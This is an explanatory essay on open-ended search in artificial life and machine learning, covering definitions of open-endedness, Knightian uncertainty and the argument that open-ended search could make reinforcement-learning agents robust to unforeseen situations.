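# Open-ended search as a general method of invention, and whether it helps agents generalise beyond their training

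## What open-ended search is and what counts as an unforeseen situation

Open-ended search is search with no final goal that keeps producing new and meaningful things. Natural evolution is the standard example. Over several billion years it led from single cells to trees, birds and people, and nothing suggests it has finished. Science and art seem to work in a similar way. Researchers in artificial life (a field that builds lifelike processes in software) and machine learning (which builds programs that improve through data or experience) would like to reproduce this on a computer. Some hope for a general method of invention. Some also hope that agents (programs that observe and act) produced by such a search would cope better with surprises.

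### Searching for the best and searching without end

Most search by computer is optimisation. Someone fixes an objective, and the program looks for the candidate that scores highest on it, then stops. A baker who wants the best possible white loaf changes the amount of water or the time in the oven, and keeps each change only if the loaf improves. She throws away a dough so wet that it runs off the board, because it makes a terrible loaf. After some months no change helps, and she stops. Now suppose she gives up the loaf as her goal and instead keeps a notebook of everything edible she makes that is unlike the earlier entries. The runny dough goes in. Weeks later she pours some into a hot pan and gets a pancake, then a thinner pancake rolled round a filling, and eventually dishes that have little to do with bread. Her notebook is an *archive*, a store of earlier results that she builds on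 and uses to judge whether new results are novel. Each result is an *artefact*, a term that covers recipes, images, programs, robot gaits and proofs. The runny dough was a *stepping stone*, because it led to a later artefact although nothing about it showed this in advance. The move from loaf to pancake is an example of *qualitative novelty*, a difference in kind rather than a new value for an existing variable, such as five more grams of salt in a loaf.

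An open-ended search has no final goal, but it still needs standards, just as the baker still insists on food she can eat. A search that accepted anything unfamiliar would never run out of results, but most of them would be junk. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes a program that looks for new routes through a maze. Once it has reached every place in the maze, it can go on generating jittery paths almost forever, but they would interest nobody.

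Attempts to build open-ended search have mostly started from *evolutionary algorithms*. These programs keep a population of candidates, copy them with small random changes, let some of the copies reproduce and discard the rest. Ordinarily the candidates that score highest on performance reproduce, which makes the program an optimiser. Stanley and colleagues observe that most such runs last a couple of days and then either converge on a solution or get stuck. But the loop doesn't require a performance score, and a different rule for which candidates reproduce makes it a different kind of search.

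### Agents and the situations they train on

The hope about surprises needs some vocabulary from machine learning, and a self-driving car is a convenient way to introduce it.

A *neural network* is a program that uses a great many adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a steering angle. Training adjusts those numbers in small steps to improve the outputs. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts in an *environment*, here a simulated road network, and receives a numerical reward for driving well instead of being given the correct outputs. Training then adjusts the numbers to increase the reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. Training is divided into *episodes*. Each episode is one drive from the start to the destination or a crash, after which the simulator resets.

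The *training distribution* is the range of situations that come up in training and how often each occurs. A self-driving car trained on American roads meets rain often, hail seldom and left-hand traffic almost never. Left-hand traffic is therefore *out-of-distribution*, meaning outside that range. Putting the car on a British road with no further training would test *zero-shot transfer*. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They consider the transfer exceedingly ambitious for a system trained only in America, and point out that human drivers manage it regularly, if uncomfortably.

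Reinforcement learning usually aims for the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the training distribution. A situation that never comes up in training has zero weight in that average, so the policy would get the same score whether it behaved sensibly there or drove into a wall. What the car does on the British road therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise. Lehman and colleagues describe this as a closed-world assumption, which holds that the agent will work in the same environment it trained in and that this environment will not change. They also say that people in the field are well aware that real deployments break the assumption, and have many partial remedies.

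"Out-of-distribution" covers quite different cases, though. Hail heavier than any in the simulator is out-of-distribution, but an engineer could have included it by increasing the hail setting. A kind of vehicle that did not exist at the time of training is also out-of-distribution, and the simulator had no setting that would have produced it.

### Risk, uncertainty and the four kinds of known and unknown

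Economists have argued about a similar distinction for a century. To explain where entrepreneurs' income comes from, Knight (1921) distinguished two kinds of ignorance about the future in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used *risk* for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with a die, or from records. A champagne maker cannot say which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages. Insurers turn fire losses into a fixed cost in the same way, by pooling many buildings. Knight used *uncertainty* for cases where no such group exists. A manufacturer considering enlarging his factory can estimate how it will turn out, and even how far to trust that estimate, but his situation is too unlike others for anyone to count successes and failures. Knight allowed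 for every gradation between cases covered by the fire insurer's tables and judgments about a wholly unique situation.

A second set of terms has since come into use alongside his. Defence engineers in the 1960s talked of "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", and the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the phrases famous in 2002. Combining "known" and "unknown" in every way gives the four categories in the table below. The labels in the second column come from Lehman and colleagues, and the examples are again about driving.

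| Cell | Label in Lehman and colleagues | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Deterministic | People are aware of the matter and know the answer | Traffic in Britain keeps to the left |
| Known unknown | Risk | People are aware of the matter and know or can estimate the odds | Rain on a given trip, with weather records to go by |
| Unknown known | Implicit knowledge | Someone has the knowledge without being able to state it | A driver slows down for a pedestrian who is about to step out, and cannot say what gave it away |
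| Unknown unknown | Knightian uncertainty | Nobody concerned has thought of the possibility, so nobody can give it odds | A trailer with a load of traffic lights, before any designer of self-driving cars had thought of one |

The trailer is a real case that Lehman and colleagues mention, in which self-driving cars have faltered at a sight people find ordinary. It also shows that whether something is an unknown unknown depends on the observer. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, recall another example from Nassim Taleb, the writer who popularised the term "black swan" for extreme and unpredictable events. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for many people, but not for those who planned them.

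More data would not always help with the bottom row. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King on the invention of the wheel. Nobody could discuss the probability of that invention beforehand, because anyone who could describe the wheel well enough to do so would already have invented it.

The label "Knightian uncertainty" in that row is a bit misleading, because it is narrower than what Knight wrote about. His manufacturer knows that the new factory will either make money or not, but he doesn't know the odds. He has no obvious cell in the table, since he can't estimate the odds and the possibilities are ones he has already thought of. Barth and Schreft, two economists who write about financial crises, instead call a measurable risk a known known and a familiar event without odds a known unknown, and they count both known unknowns and unknown unknowns as Knightian.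 They note that Knight never stated whether people under uncertainty know all the possible outcomes, but they read him as implying that people do. Knight came closest to the bottom row in an afterthought to a list, where he added "for completeness" events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgment.

If engineers can imagine an event but do not know how often it happens, they can still put it in the simulator at a guessed frequency, and the agent gets some practice. They cannot do this with an event they have not thought of. So the unforeseen situations that matter most here are those that the engineers never thought of and that differ in kind from anything they put into the training.

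Not everyone accepts that this category deserves special treatment. Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as a representative sceptic, rejected Knight's distinction and held that economists may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Knight himself conceded part of this. He wrote that when a person faces a single decision, it makes no difference to their conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people put their opinion in the form of odds anyway. Similarly, a neural network will produce probabilities for any input, including inputs for which its training gives it no basis. But Friedman's claim covers only conceivable events, and people don't assign a probability to an event that nobody has conceived of.

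### Where the idea came from

In the 1990s researchers built artificial-life worlds such as Thomas Ray's Tierra, populated them with small evolving programs or creatures, and waited for their complexity to grow dramatically. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of measurements to test whether such a world was open-ended. At least one world, Alastair Channon's Geb, later passed the hardest of these tests. Passing it settled little, because anyone watching could see how far all these systems were from nature, as Stanley and colleagues put it. Creatures learned to chase each other or to grow faster, but little else developed.

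In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley separated open-ended search from miniature worlds by introducing novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that selects candidates only for being different from what the search has already found. It needs no particular world or objective, so people can apply it to nearly anything for which they can measure how much two candidates differ.

In a 2017 essay, Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros presented open-endedness as a grand challenge of computer science that almost nobody had heard of. They looked forward to endless new music, buildings and drinks, but wrote that no evolutionary algorithm had yet shown even a hint of nature's creativity. Novelty search and related algorithms, they argued, would inevitably stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many interesting ways for a robot to walk. They thought the algorithms also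 needed to invent new *problems* along with new solutions. Trees, for example, were a solution to the problem of staying alive, and their existence made the giraffe's way of life possible.

Stanley returned to the motivation in a short essay, *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019), where he ranked open-endedness alongside artificial intelligence among the great computational challenges. He considered turning it into an algorithm a challenge for the future. The connection with Knight comes from the 2025 paper, whose five authors include Lehman and Stanley. A small group of people thus devised the best-known method, issued the challenge and made the case for robustness. This is common in a young field, but it makes results from outside the group more valuable.

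### Two claims and the evidence each would need

Some researchers claim that people can abstract ongoing creative search into a method that works in almost any domain and keeps producing qualitatively new things. Lehman and colleagues rely on an analogy with humans, who carry on open-ended search in architecture, songs, beverages, scientific papers and algorithms. Stanley and colleagues had earlier hypothesised that life on Earth is one member of a class of open-ended systems. They saw no more reason to think it the only one than to think that birds are the only possible form of flight.

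To be a general method of invention, open-ended search must work in many domains and keep producing new things indefinitely. The familiar examples meet only one of these requirements. Novelty search can be applied in almost any domain but soon stops producing anything new, while biological evolution has not stopped but is a single run in a single medium. Good evidence would show one procedure working in several unrelated domains, with an accurate account of how much its builders had to supply by hand in each. It would include long runs in which new kinds of artefact still appear late, as judged by something other than the novelty measure that drives the program. It would also compare the procedure with plain optimisation and random search, using the same amount of computation. The history of life and culture is weaker evidence because it shows that open-ended processes exist, but not whether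 anyone can write one as a program.

Lehman and colleagues suggest that open-ended search can help make agents robust to unknown unknowns. They define this robustness as the capacity to succeed, or at least to fail gracefully, in novel situations that nobody could foresee. Their intuition is that a search that continually creates qualitative novelty will continually confront its agents with challenges they have not met. As of January 2025, they knew of no work that had used open-endedness to attack the problem directly. There was some evidence of better out-of-distribution performance on specific tasks, but in limited ways that involved no new qualitative dimensions.

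To test this claim, experimenters would have to train two groups of agents with the same amount of computation, one through open-ended search and one conventionally, and then compare them without further training in *held-out environments*, which are reserved for testing. These environments would have to differ in kind from those used in training. If the agents trained on hills and the test is a steeper hill, a good result is little evidence of how they would handle unknown unknowns. No test can be entirely unforeseen, because somebody has to build it. Barth and Schreft point out that people can only classify a previously unknown event after it has happened. The nearest substitutes are tests built by people who had no part in the training, and records of how agents performed when the world changed after deployment.

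Confirming one claim would not confirm the other. A program that kept inventing new kinds of chair for a century would confirm the claim about invention, but it would not show whether open-ended search makes agents more robust, because a chair has no policy to test. An agent with ordinary training on enough varied data might also turn out to handle surprises well, which would make open-ended search unnecessary for that purpose, however inventive the search was.

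## Definitions of open-endedness and what domain independence requires

Checking either claim requires a way to tell an open-ended search from one that merely keeps running. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) point out that "end" can mean a stopping point or a goal. A clock has no stopping point but repeats the same twelve hours, while a die roll has no goal but is over in a second. Evolution has neither kind of end. Most definitions also mention novelty or complexity, which Banzhaf and colleagues complain are hard to define. Two more recent definitions try to make novelty precise by bringing in an observer.

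### A definition based on prediction

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that produces a sequence of artefacts and an observer who tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. After seeing the first *t* artefacts, the observer predicts a later artefact, number *T*. The *loss* ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ ] stands for the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

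*Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

*Learnability:* for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, every future artefact would eventually be followed by one that is harder to predict, though easier ones may come in between. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always improves the observer's predictions of later artefacts.

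The table gives invented losses for three systems. Each cell shows the loss on the fourth, fifth and sixth artefacts, in that order.

| Artefacts seen so far | Television static | Jukebox | Aircraft designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 6, 6, 6 | 5, 7, 9 |
| 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 6, 8 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 5, 7 |

The static consists of dots that the observer already knows are random. Her losses don't rise from the fourth picture to the sixth or fall as she watches, so the static fails both conditions. The jukebox plays the same twenty records in random order. She learns something about the collection from each record, so her losses fall, but the sixth record is no harder to predict than the fourth. The jukebox therefore fails on novelty, and once she knows the whole collection, it fails on learnability too. The aircraft come from a workshop that keeps improving its designs.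 Later designs are harder to predict, and studying each one helps her predict the others. If this never stops, the workshop is open-ended for her.

Hughes and colleagues say the language models of 2024 are in roughly the same position as the jukebox. Developers train them on a fixed collection of data, so an observer who could model that collection would eventually find nothing new in their output. Hughes and colleagues add that retraining a model on new data, or combining it with an outside check on validity, might change this.

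An agent rewarded for seeing things it cannot predict may keep watching television static, because the next picture is always unpredictable. This is known as the "noisy TV" problem. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, note that novelty search can also confuse noise with novelty. Hughes and colleagues consider two versions of the problem. In the first, an observer who is new to static can learn for a while, until she knows how often each kind of dot appears. They write that the static then loses its novelty, but under their formula it never had any, since every future picture is equally hard to predict from the start. In the second, someone with a remote control keeps switching to a random, unrelated channel. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one, so the television does not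 meet the learnability requirement.

The learnability condition is strict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles until her memory is full. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule becomes harder, and the condition fails. They suggest a weaker version, in which a longer history may increase the loss, but only with a small probability. They also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on billions of game variants in a simulated world. They put its limit at about one month of training, because novelty began to level off after that.

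### A definition that requires only new tokens

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues had proposed a simpler definition a year earlier, in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023). They thought existing definitions mixed open-endedness up with other properties, such as autonomy and curiosity, and wanted to isolate what was specific to it. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce another token that is new to that observer. A token can be anything the process produces, such as a goal, a behaviour or a body. The number of different tokens therefore has no upper limit, because each new token is eventually followed by another.

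This definition doesn't require later tokens to be harder to predict, or the observer to learn anything from earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues see the exclusion of static as an advantage of their own definition. Sigaud and colleagues also concede that theirs admits trivial cases. For an undemanding observer, an agent whose goal is to count to 10, then to 11, then to 12 qualifies, and so does a robot whose target speed keeps rising forever towards its maximum.

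They suggest two remedies. One is for the observer to be stricter and accept only tokens that are "substantially new". The other is to require the process to produce new *spaces* of goals as well as new goals within each space. For example, all target speeds belong to one space, and stacking blocks would belong to another. But they admit that a process could also generate a trivial series of spaces, so this remedy needs further conditions too.

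### Novelty in kind and novelty in degree

The stricter definition from Hughes and colleagues has a similar problem. Consider a program that prints 0, then repeatedly tosses a coin, adds or subtracts 1 and prints the result. An observer's best guess for any later number is the last number she saw. If she has seen t numbers and the loss is her squared error, her average loss on the T-th number is T − t, the number of coin tosses in between. After three numbers, her average losses on the fourth, fifth and sixth are 1, 2 and 3, compared with 2, 3 and 4 after only two numbers. Later numbers are always harder to predict and a longer history always helps, so the program meets both conditions indefinitely, even though it only changes the value of one variable.

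The same coin-tossing program is a problem for Hughes and colleagues' suggestion, made "somewhat imprecisely", that an open-ended system induces Knightian uncertainty in an observer who is learning. Anyone can calculate the odds of every number the program might print, so it is a case of risk in Knight's sense and contains no unknown unknowns.

Banzhaf and colleagues have a better vocabulary, which classifies novelty relative to a model, meaning a description of a system's parts and variables. *Variation* is a new value within the model, such as a longer beak on a finch or a new price for an existing product. *Innovation* changes the model, as when a new species or a new product appears. *Emergence* changes the concepts from which people build models. It happened when single cells first formed an organised body, and when people first pooled their resources in a company. The second company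 was only an innovation, because the concept of a company already existed.

The coin-tossing program produces only variation. In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025), who co-wrote the 2016 paper, states that continual variation is not enough for open-endedness because it only explores a space fixed in advance. She acknowledges that this makes open-endedness extremely hard to achieve. Many simulations have fixed code that determines everything that can happen in them, so they cannot qualify however long they run. She thinks a program would need to be able to change its own code.

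Hughes and colleagues could reply that the observer decides what is interesting by choosing the loss. An observer who ignores changes in a number and counts only new kinds of variable would find nothing novel in the coin-tossing program. That is a fair reply, but it requires someone to distinguish differences in kind from differences in degree before the predicting starts. Banzhaf and colleagues face the same problem. If a biologist's model already includes both of the species into which a population will split, the split doesn't count as an innovation.

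### Who chooses the observer

Whether a system counts as open-ended can therefore depend heavily on the observer, which Hughes and colleagues call a free parameter "of great importance". They give the example of a mouse, an aerospace engineering student and a superintelligent alien looking at the same series of aircraft designs. The mouse may find the designs novel but can't learn from them. The alien understands them but may know too much about aircraft to find them novel. Only the student finds them both novel and learnable. Similarly, someone who knew perfect play in the board game Go would never be surprised by AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. An average player would eventually stop learning from its moves, while an expert could keep learning for longer.

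This gives experimenters a lot of freedom. They could make a dull system look open-ended by picking an observer who knows little, or an inventive one look dull by picking an observer who knows a great deal. Hughes and colleagues require only that the loss be fixed without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artefacts and invent a novel and learnable series of its own. They also argue that once the observer is fixed, open-endedness is objective and testable. For example, researchers could ask people to predict a system's output and record how well they do.

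They suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if "reasonable" means that their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every explanation a computer could express and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. Another drawback of using it as the standard is that such an observer would eventually work out any program that runs without randomness or outside input, and would then find almost nothing the program did surprising. A human, however, might find the same program fascinating for decades.

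The claim about robustness faces a further difficulty, because an observer's surprise doesn't measure what an agent can do. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2023) describe a process that trains an agent on an endless range of mazes while steadily enlarging its memory. The process may score highly on novelty, but the agent can still only solve mazes. They say that counting the tasks on which the agent has improved doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may struggle with each new maze before mastering it, and each would then add to the count.

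### Whether a fixed test can detect open-endedness

Some researchers doubt that any measure chosen in advance could capture open-endedness. Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that an open-ended system will eventually do things that its current model does not cover, so a measure based on that model will miss them. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) summarises Stepney and Hickinbotham's study of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which strings of symbols copy one another. Parasites appeared, and the other strings developed a range of defences against them. Stepney and Hickinbotham first applied measures that work for any evolving system, then designed new ones for the particular defences they had found. They think researchers will have to do the same wherever open-endedness is involved.

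In the same special issue, Alastair Channon takes the opposite approach, combining five existing methods into a standard procedure that tracks adaptive novelty, accumulated success, diversity and complexity. A standard procedure lets researchers compare systems, which is difficult if everyone designs new measures after seeing the results. But researchers still have to decide what to count. For example, *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) applies statistics of this kind to a simulated tree of life, using the creatures' genes as its "components". A new way of life that used only existing genes would therefore not register as a new component.

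A system can also satisfy a list of requirements without settling the argument over what counts as open-ended. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) discusses a simple evolving program whose creator, Arend Hintze, claimed that it met every requirement anyone had proposed. Hintze concluded that researchers should stop pursuing open-endedness and work on defining complexity and diversity properly.

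Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham and think that measurement is possible and important. Their definition avoids part of the objection because the observer keeps learning, so the model keeps changing, but the loss stays fixed. If the loss covered only how a robot walked and the robot began to sing, the observer would record nothing unusual. A fixed loss can therefore show that a system keeps becoming more surprising in respects that somebody thought of beforehand, but it may miss novelty that nobody expected. It seems sensible to try a standard measure first and add specific ones later, provided that researchers report which measures they chose after seeing the results.

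### What a search still needs from its domain

Banzhaf and colleagues consider open-endedness a generic property, found in languages, legal systems, economies and mathematics as well as in biology. Even if they are right, a single program might not be able to carry on the search in all of those domains. The basic loop is general: take something from the archive, change it, check that it is valid, compare it with what is already there and store it if it is different enough. But each step needs something from the domain, as the table shows for two examples.

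| What the search needs | Robot gaits | Mathematical proofs | Most general version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representation | Settings of the robot's controller | Lines in a formal language | Text or program code |
| A way to vary it | Small random changes to the settings | Changes to some of the steps | Rewriting by a language model |
| A measure of difference | Where the robot ends up | Which ideas the proof uses | Judgment by a language model, or prediction loss |
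| A test of validity | Whether the robot stays upright | Whether a proof-checking program accepts it | None |

Ordinary optimisation is general in much the same sense. It also needs a representation and a way to vary it, as well as a score for each candidate. Open-ended search doesn't need a score, which is an advantage where nobody knows what to aim for, but it does need a measure of difference.

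Program code is probably the closest to a universal representation, since it can describe almost anything a computer can handle, but researchers have used many others. Momennejad and Raileanu list systems that search over descriptions of behaviour, collections of tasks, pieces of code and libraries of skills. They criticise existing systems for mostly learning to cope with variation within one environment or one family of generated games. They propose that agents instead learn a small set of basic operations, such as comparing and retrieving, and rules for combining them. If one such set were enough for very different worlds, it would be more general than any of these representations.

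Variation was long a serious obstacle because random changes to a program usually break it. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models can be general-purpose sources of variation, since they can rewrite a text or a program so that it still makes sense. This is the strongest reason to think that the method has become more general since novelty search appeared. But in 2024 they still considered extending the evolution of code beyond specific domains an open problem.

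A general measure of difference is harder to find. In novelty search, experimenters usually hand-pick the few features that count. Enhanced POET, a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated walkers, compares courses by how a group of agents ranks on them. This method works for many kinds of environment but not for proofs or chairs. A language model can compare almost anything that people can put into words, and Hughes and colleagues argue that it has learned human notions of what is interesting from its training data. It is a convenient observer, but still only one particular observer, and its comparisons could be poor for artefacts unlike anything people have written about. Jiang and colleagues think that a general measure would need a general way to represent tasks and would also have to account for how the agent behaves in them.

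Validity depends most on the domain. Hughes and colleagues cite Soros and Stanley, who held that open-ended evolution requires every individual to meet some minimal criterion before it can reproduce. In nature, the criterion is roughly living long enough to have offspring. In formal mathematics, one proof checker can test results from the whole field, often within seconds. A simulator can test a walking robot to the extent that the simulated physics is accurate. A language model may be able to recognise a sensible-looking bridge design, but engineers still have to calculate whether the bridge would stand. People have to taste new drinks, which limits how fast a search for them can go.

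## The argument that open-ended search bears on unforeseen situations

None of these definitions requires a search to produce agents that cope well with surprises. The argument that open-ended search could help produce such agents comes mainly from Lehman and colleagues, who compare machine learning with biological evolution. Animals often cope with conditions that none of their ancestors met, as zebra mussels did when ships carried them from Europe to the Great Lakes. Lehman and colleagues ask which features of evolution produce this robustness, and whether engineers could build them into a program.

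### Two strategies for an uncertain future

Engineers who want a robust self-driving car usually collect as many driving situations as they can and add others they think might come up. They train one policy on the whole collection until it stops improving, then put it on the road. Lehman and colleagues call this *anticipate-and-train*. When the car fails at something new, the engineers repeat the strategy by adding that situation to the collection and training again.

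The alternative, *diversify-and-filter*, keeps many different solutions at once and lets unforeseen events remove the ones that fail. For example, a few of the fifty restaurants in a town might deliver. If an epidemic closes every dining room, those few stay in business, even though none of their owners started delivering because they expected an epidemic. The survivors then open new branches, which differ from each other. Lehman and colleagues think that evolution, market competition and science all work largely in this way.

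In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had already suggested that engineers should learn from biology. He argued that every AI system has to act without a complete model of the world. For example, nobody can list everything that must be true for a car to start, because the list would have to include the absence of a potato in the tailpipe. He also thought that optimisation made the problem worse, because the best solution according to the model often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. But organisms survive with poor models of the world. Populations contain diverse individuals, which Dietterich compared to an investor's portfolio. Many organisms have several chemical pathways for making the same vital molecule, and species spread out, so that a local drought or fire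 doesn't reach all their members.

Lehman and colleagues illustrate the danger of optimisation with an airliner. Carrying only enough fuel to reach the destination saves a little on every normal flight, so an optimiser given only normal flights would remove the reserve. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) reports a similar problem in games. It tested a large collection of fixed strategies for poker and the iterated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate), then introduced various novelties. Even highly optimised strategies could be surprisingly fragile. But these strategies could not adapt, so the experiment is evidence against relying on a fixed optimum and provides little evidence about whether diversity would do better.

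Dietterich summarised the lesson in his slides *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) as "You can't overfit if you don't optimize". To overfit is to learn peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. The slogan goes too far, because natural selection can also fit a population too closely to its past. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years before better-adapted predators, such as early jawed fish, drove them into decline.

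### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Much of the 2025 paper is a critique of reinforcement learning. The usual theory describes the environment as a *Markov decision process*, a fixed set of rules that gives the odds of each next state and the reward for every action. Researchers have relaxed the assumption of fixed rules in many ways, such as by letting the odds vary within bounds. Lehman and colleagues object that a person still has to choose the bounds, and so must anticipate how the world might change.

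*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent on two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new values within these ranges at every step, so past payouts are no guide. The agent compares the worst case for each machine and should play the second, because 0.4 is better than 0.3. This approach helps in the situation of Knight's manufacturer, who knows what might happen but not the odds. It would not help if a slot machine began giving electric shocks, because the ranges the experimenters supplied cover only payout probabilities.

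Lehman and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that machine learning largely overlooks the problem. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes a growing branch of the field that reasons with imprecise probabilities, such as ranges, because single numbers represent ignorance badly.

Another possible remedy is *meta-learning*, in which researchers train an agent on many tasks so that it learns each new one quickly. Lehman and colleagues argue that the agent's world is still closed, because somebody specifies the range of tasks. Suppose a household robot trains in a million simulated kitchens that differ in their cupboards and taps. The best policy in a new kitchen is to open a few cupboards, work out which type of kitchen it is and carry out the routine already learned for that type. The robot never has to acquire a skill that training didn't cover, so it may be helpless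 in a house where water comes from a well in the yard.

This shows that training doesn't require a general ability to learn, but such an ability could still emerge. If a network's capacity is limited, one general way of learning might be easier to store than a million routines. Lehman and colleagues allow that something similar may happen in language models, which can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

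The critique also covers time. Reinforcement learning usually treats episodes as sealed off from each other. A robot that finishes a little faster by straining its motors pays no penalty for wear that builds up over hundreds of episodes. Within an episode, most algorithms also *discount* later rewards. They maximise

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps further on has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is less than two minutes, and a penalty of a million points at that distance would count for only about 43. Engineers can raise γ to 0.9999, which gives the same penalty about 90% of its full weight, but the totals then vary more and training slows down. Evolution has no such cut-off, since a lineage can die out because of a feature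 it acquired millions of years earlier.

But worn motors and delayed crashes are foreseeable. Engineers could extend the horizon and join up the episodes without preparing a car for anything they hadn't thought of. Of the three criticisms, only the one about fixed environments directly concerns unknown unknowns. The other two matter indirectly, because if surprises are rare, a learner needs a long record to learn which habits help with them.

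### The unfamiliar mushroom

Lehman and colleagues dispute the objection that a large enough network, trained on enough data, will generalise sensibly to new situations. They give the example of an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then finds a species it has never seen, whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. A network that interpolates, or fills in the gaps between known examples, will tend to classify the mushroom as food. A sensible forager leaves it alone, because missing a meal is much better than risking death.

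Suppose a meal gains the agent 1 point and death loses it 1,000. If the agent thinks the mushroom is 99% likely to be safe, the expected reward from eating it is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so even an ordinary reward-maximiser refuses. If the network's estimate is 99.99%, the expected reward is 0.9999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, and the agent eats. The danger here comes from a confident probability based on species that may have nothing to do with the new one, rather than from maximising reward.

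Engineers could add a detector that warns the agent when something is unfamiliar. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) reviews how well such detectors work on images. Dietterich found that networks trained to tell known categories apart mostly respond to the absence of familiar features and don't register new ones. Such a network would classify an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant, because wings don't affect how it identifies elephants. The better methods scored between 0.73 and 0.91, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Dietterich expects models trained on much broader data to represent new objects better, which should improve detection. But even with a perfect detector, the agent would still have to work out what to do. It can safely leave a strange mushroom alone, but stopping dead on a motorway because of a strange vehicle may be unsafe.

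Friedman would probably say that the forager just needs a sensible probability that an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous. That is reasonable for mushrooms, since she knows that unfamiliar species exist and that some mushrooms kill. His approach is harder to apply to events that nobody has conceived of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes these from Knight's uncertainty and uses Kay and King's term for them, "radical uncertainty". A follower of Friedman could still assign some probability to "something else", and this might justify carrying spare fuel or driving more slowly, but it would not help a car decide what to do about a trailer full of traffic lights.

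Lehman and colleagues suspect that unknown unknowns may resist mathematical treatment. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) has since treated part of the problem mathematically. It models an agent whose list of possible states grows as it encounters new ones. The agent gives each new state a neutral starting value and carries on learning. The paper proves a limit on the agent's *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and what the agent gets, that is competitive with the limits for methods that never face unknown states. This result covers how an agent can learn after discovering something new, but the agent plays repeated episodes, so it can do badly the first time and try again, unlike a person who has eaten a deadly mushroom.

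### Four conditions in evolution

Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's robustness to four conditions that work together. The table sets them beside common practice in reinforcement learning.

| Condition | In evolution | In typical reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| An open-ended search space | Mutations can alter the body, the brain and the way an animal learns | Engineers fix the network's structure and the learning algorithm, and training adjusts only the numbers |
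| Continual diversification | New variants and species keep appearing | Training produces one policy |
| Adaptations that create new situations for others | A plant that evolves a poison changes life for the insects that eat it | Experimenters choose the situations |
| Persistence as a filter | Lineages that can't cope die out, whether after one generation or a million | The agent earns a score in each episode, and distant consequences barely count |

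Lehman and colleagues describe each organism as an implicit bet about how to persist. Some bets concern behaviour. Toads avoid large moving things, a rule simple enough to work on a predator no toad has met. Other bets concern a lineage's *evolvability*, its capacity to produce useful variation later. A single mutation can give a person a sixth working finger on each hand, because human development reuses the instructions for making fingers.

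The second and third conditions reinforce each other. A new adaptation may or may not help the organism that has it, but it also creates a situation that neighbouring organisms have not faced before, so evolution keeps producing both new adaptations and new tests of them. Open-endedness matters to the argument because if diversification stopped, new adaptations would stop appearing, and so would many of the unforeseen situations that test them.

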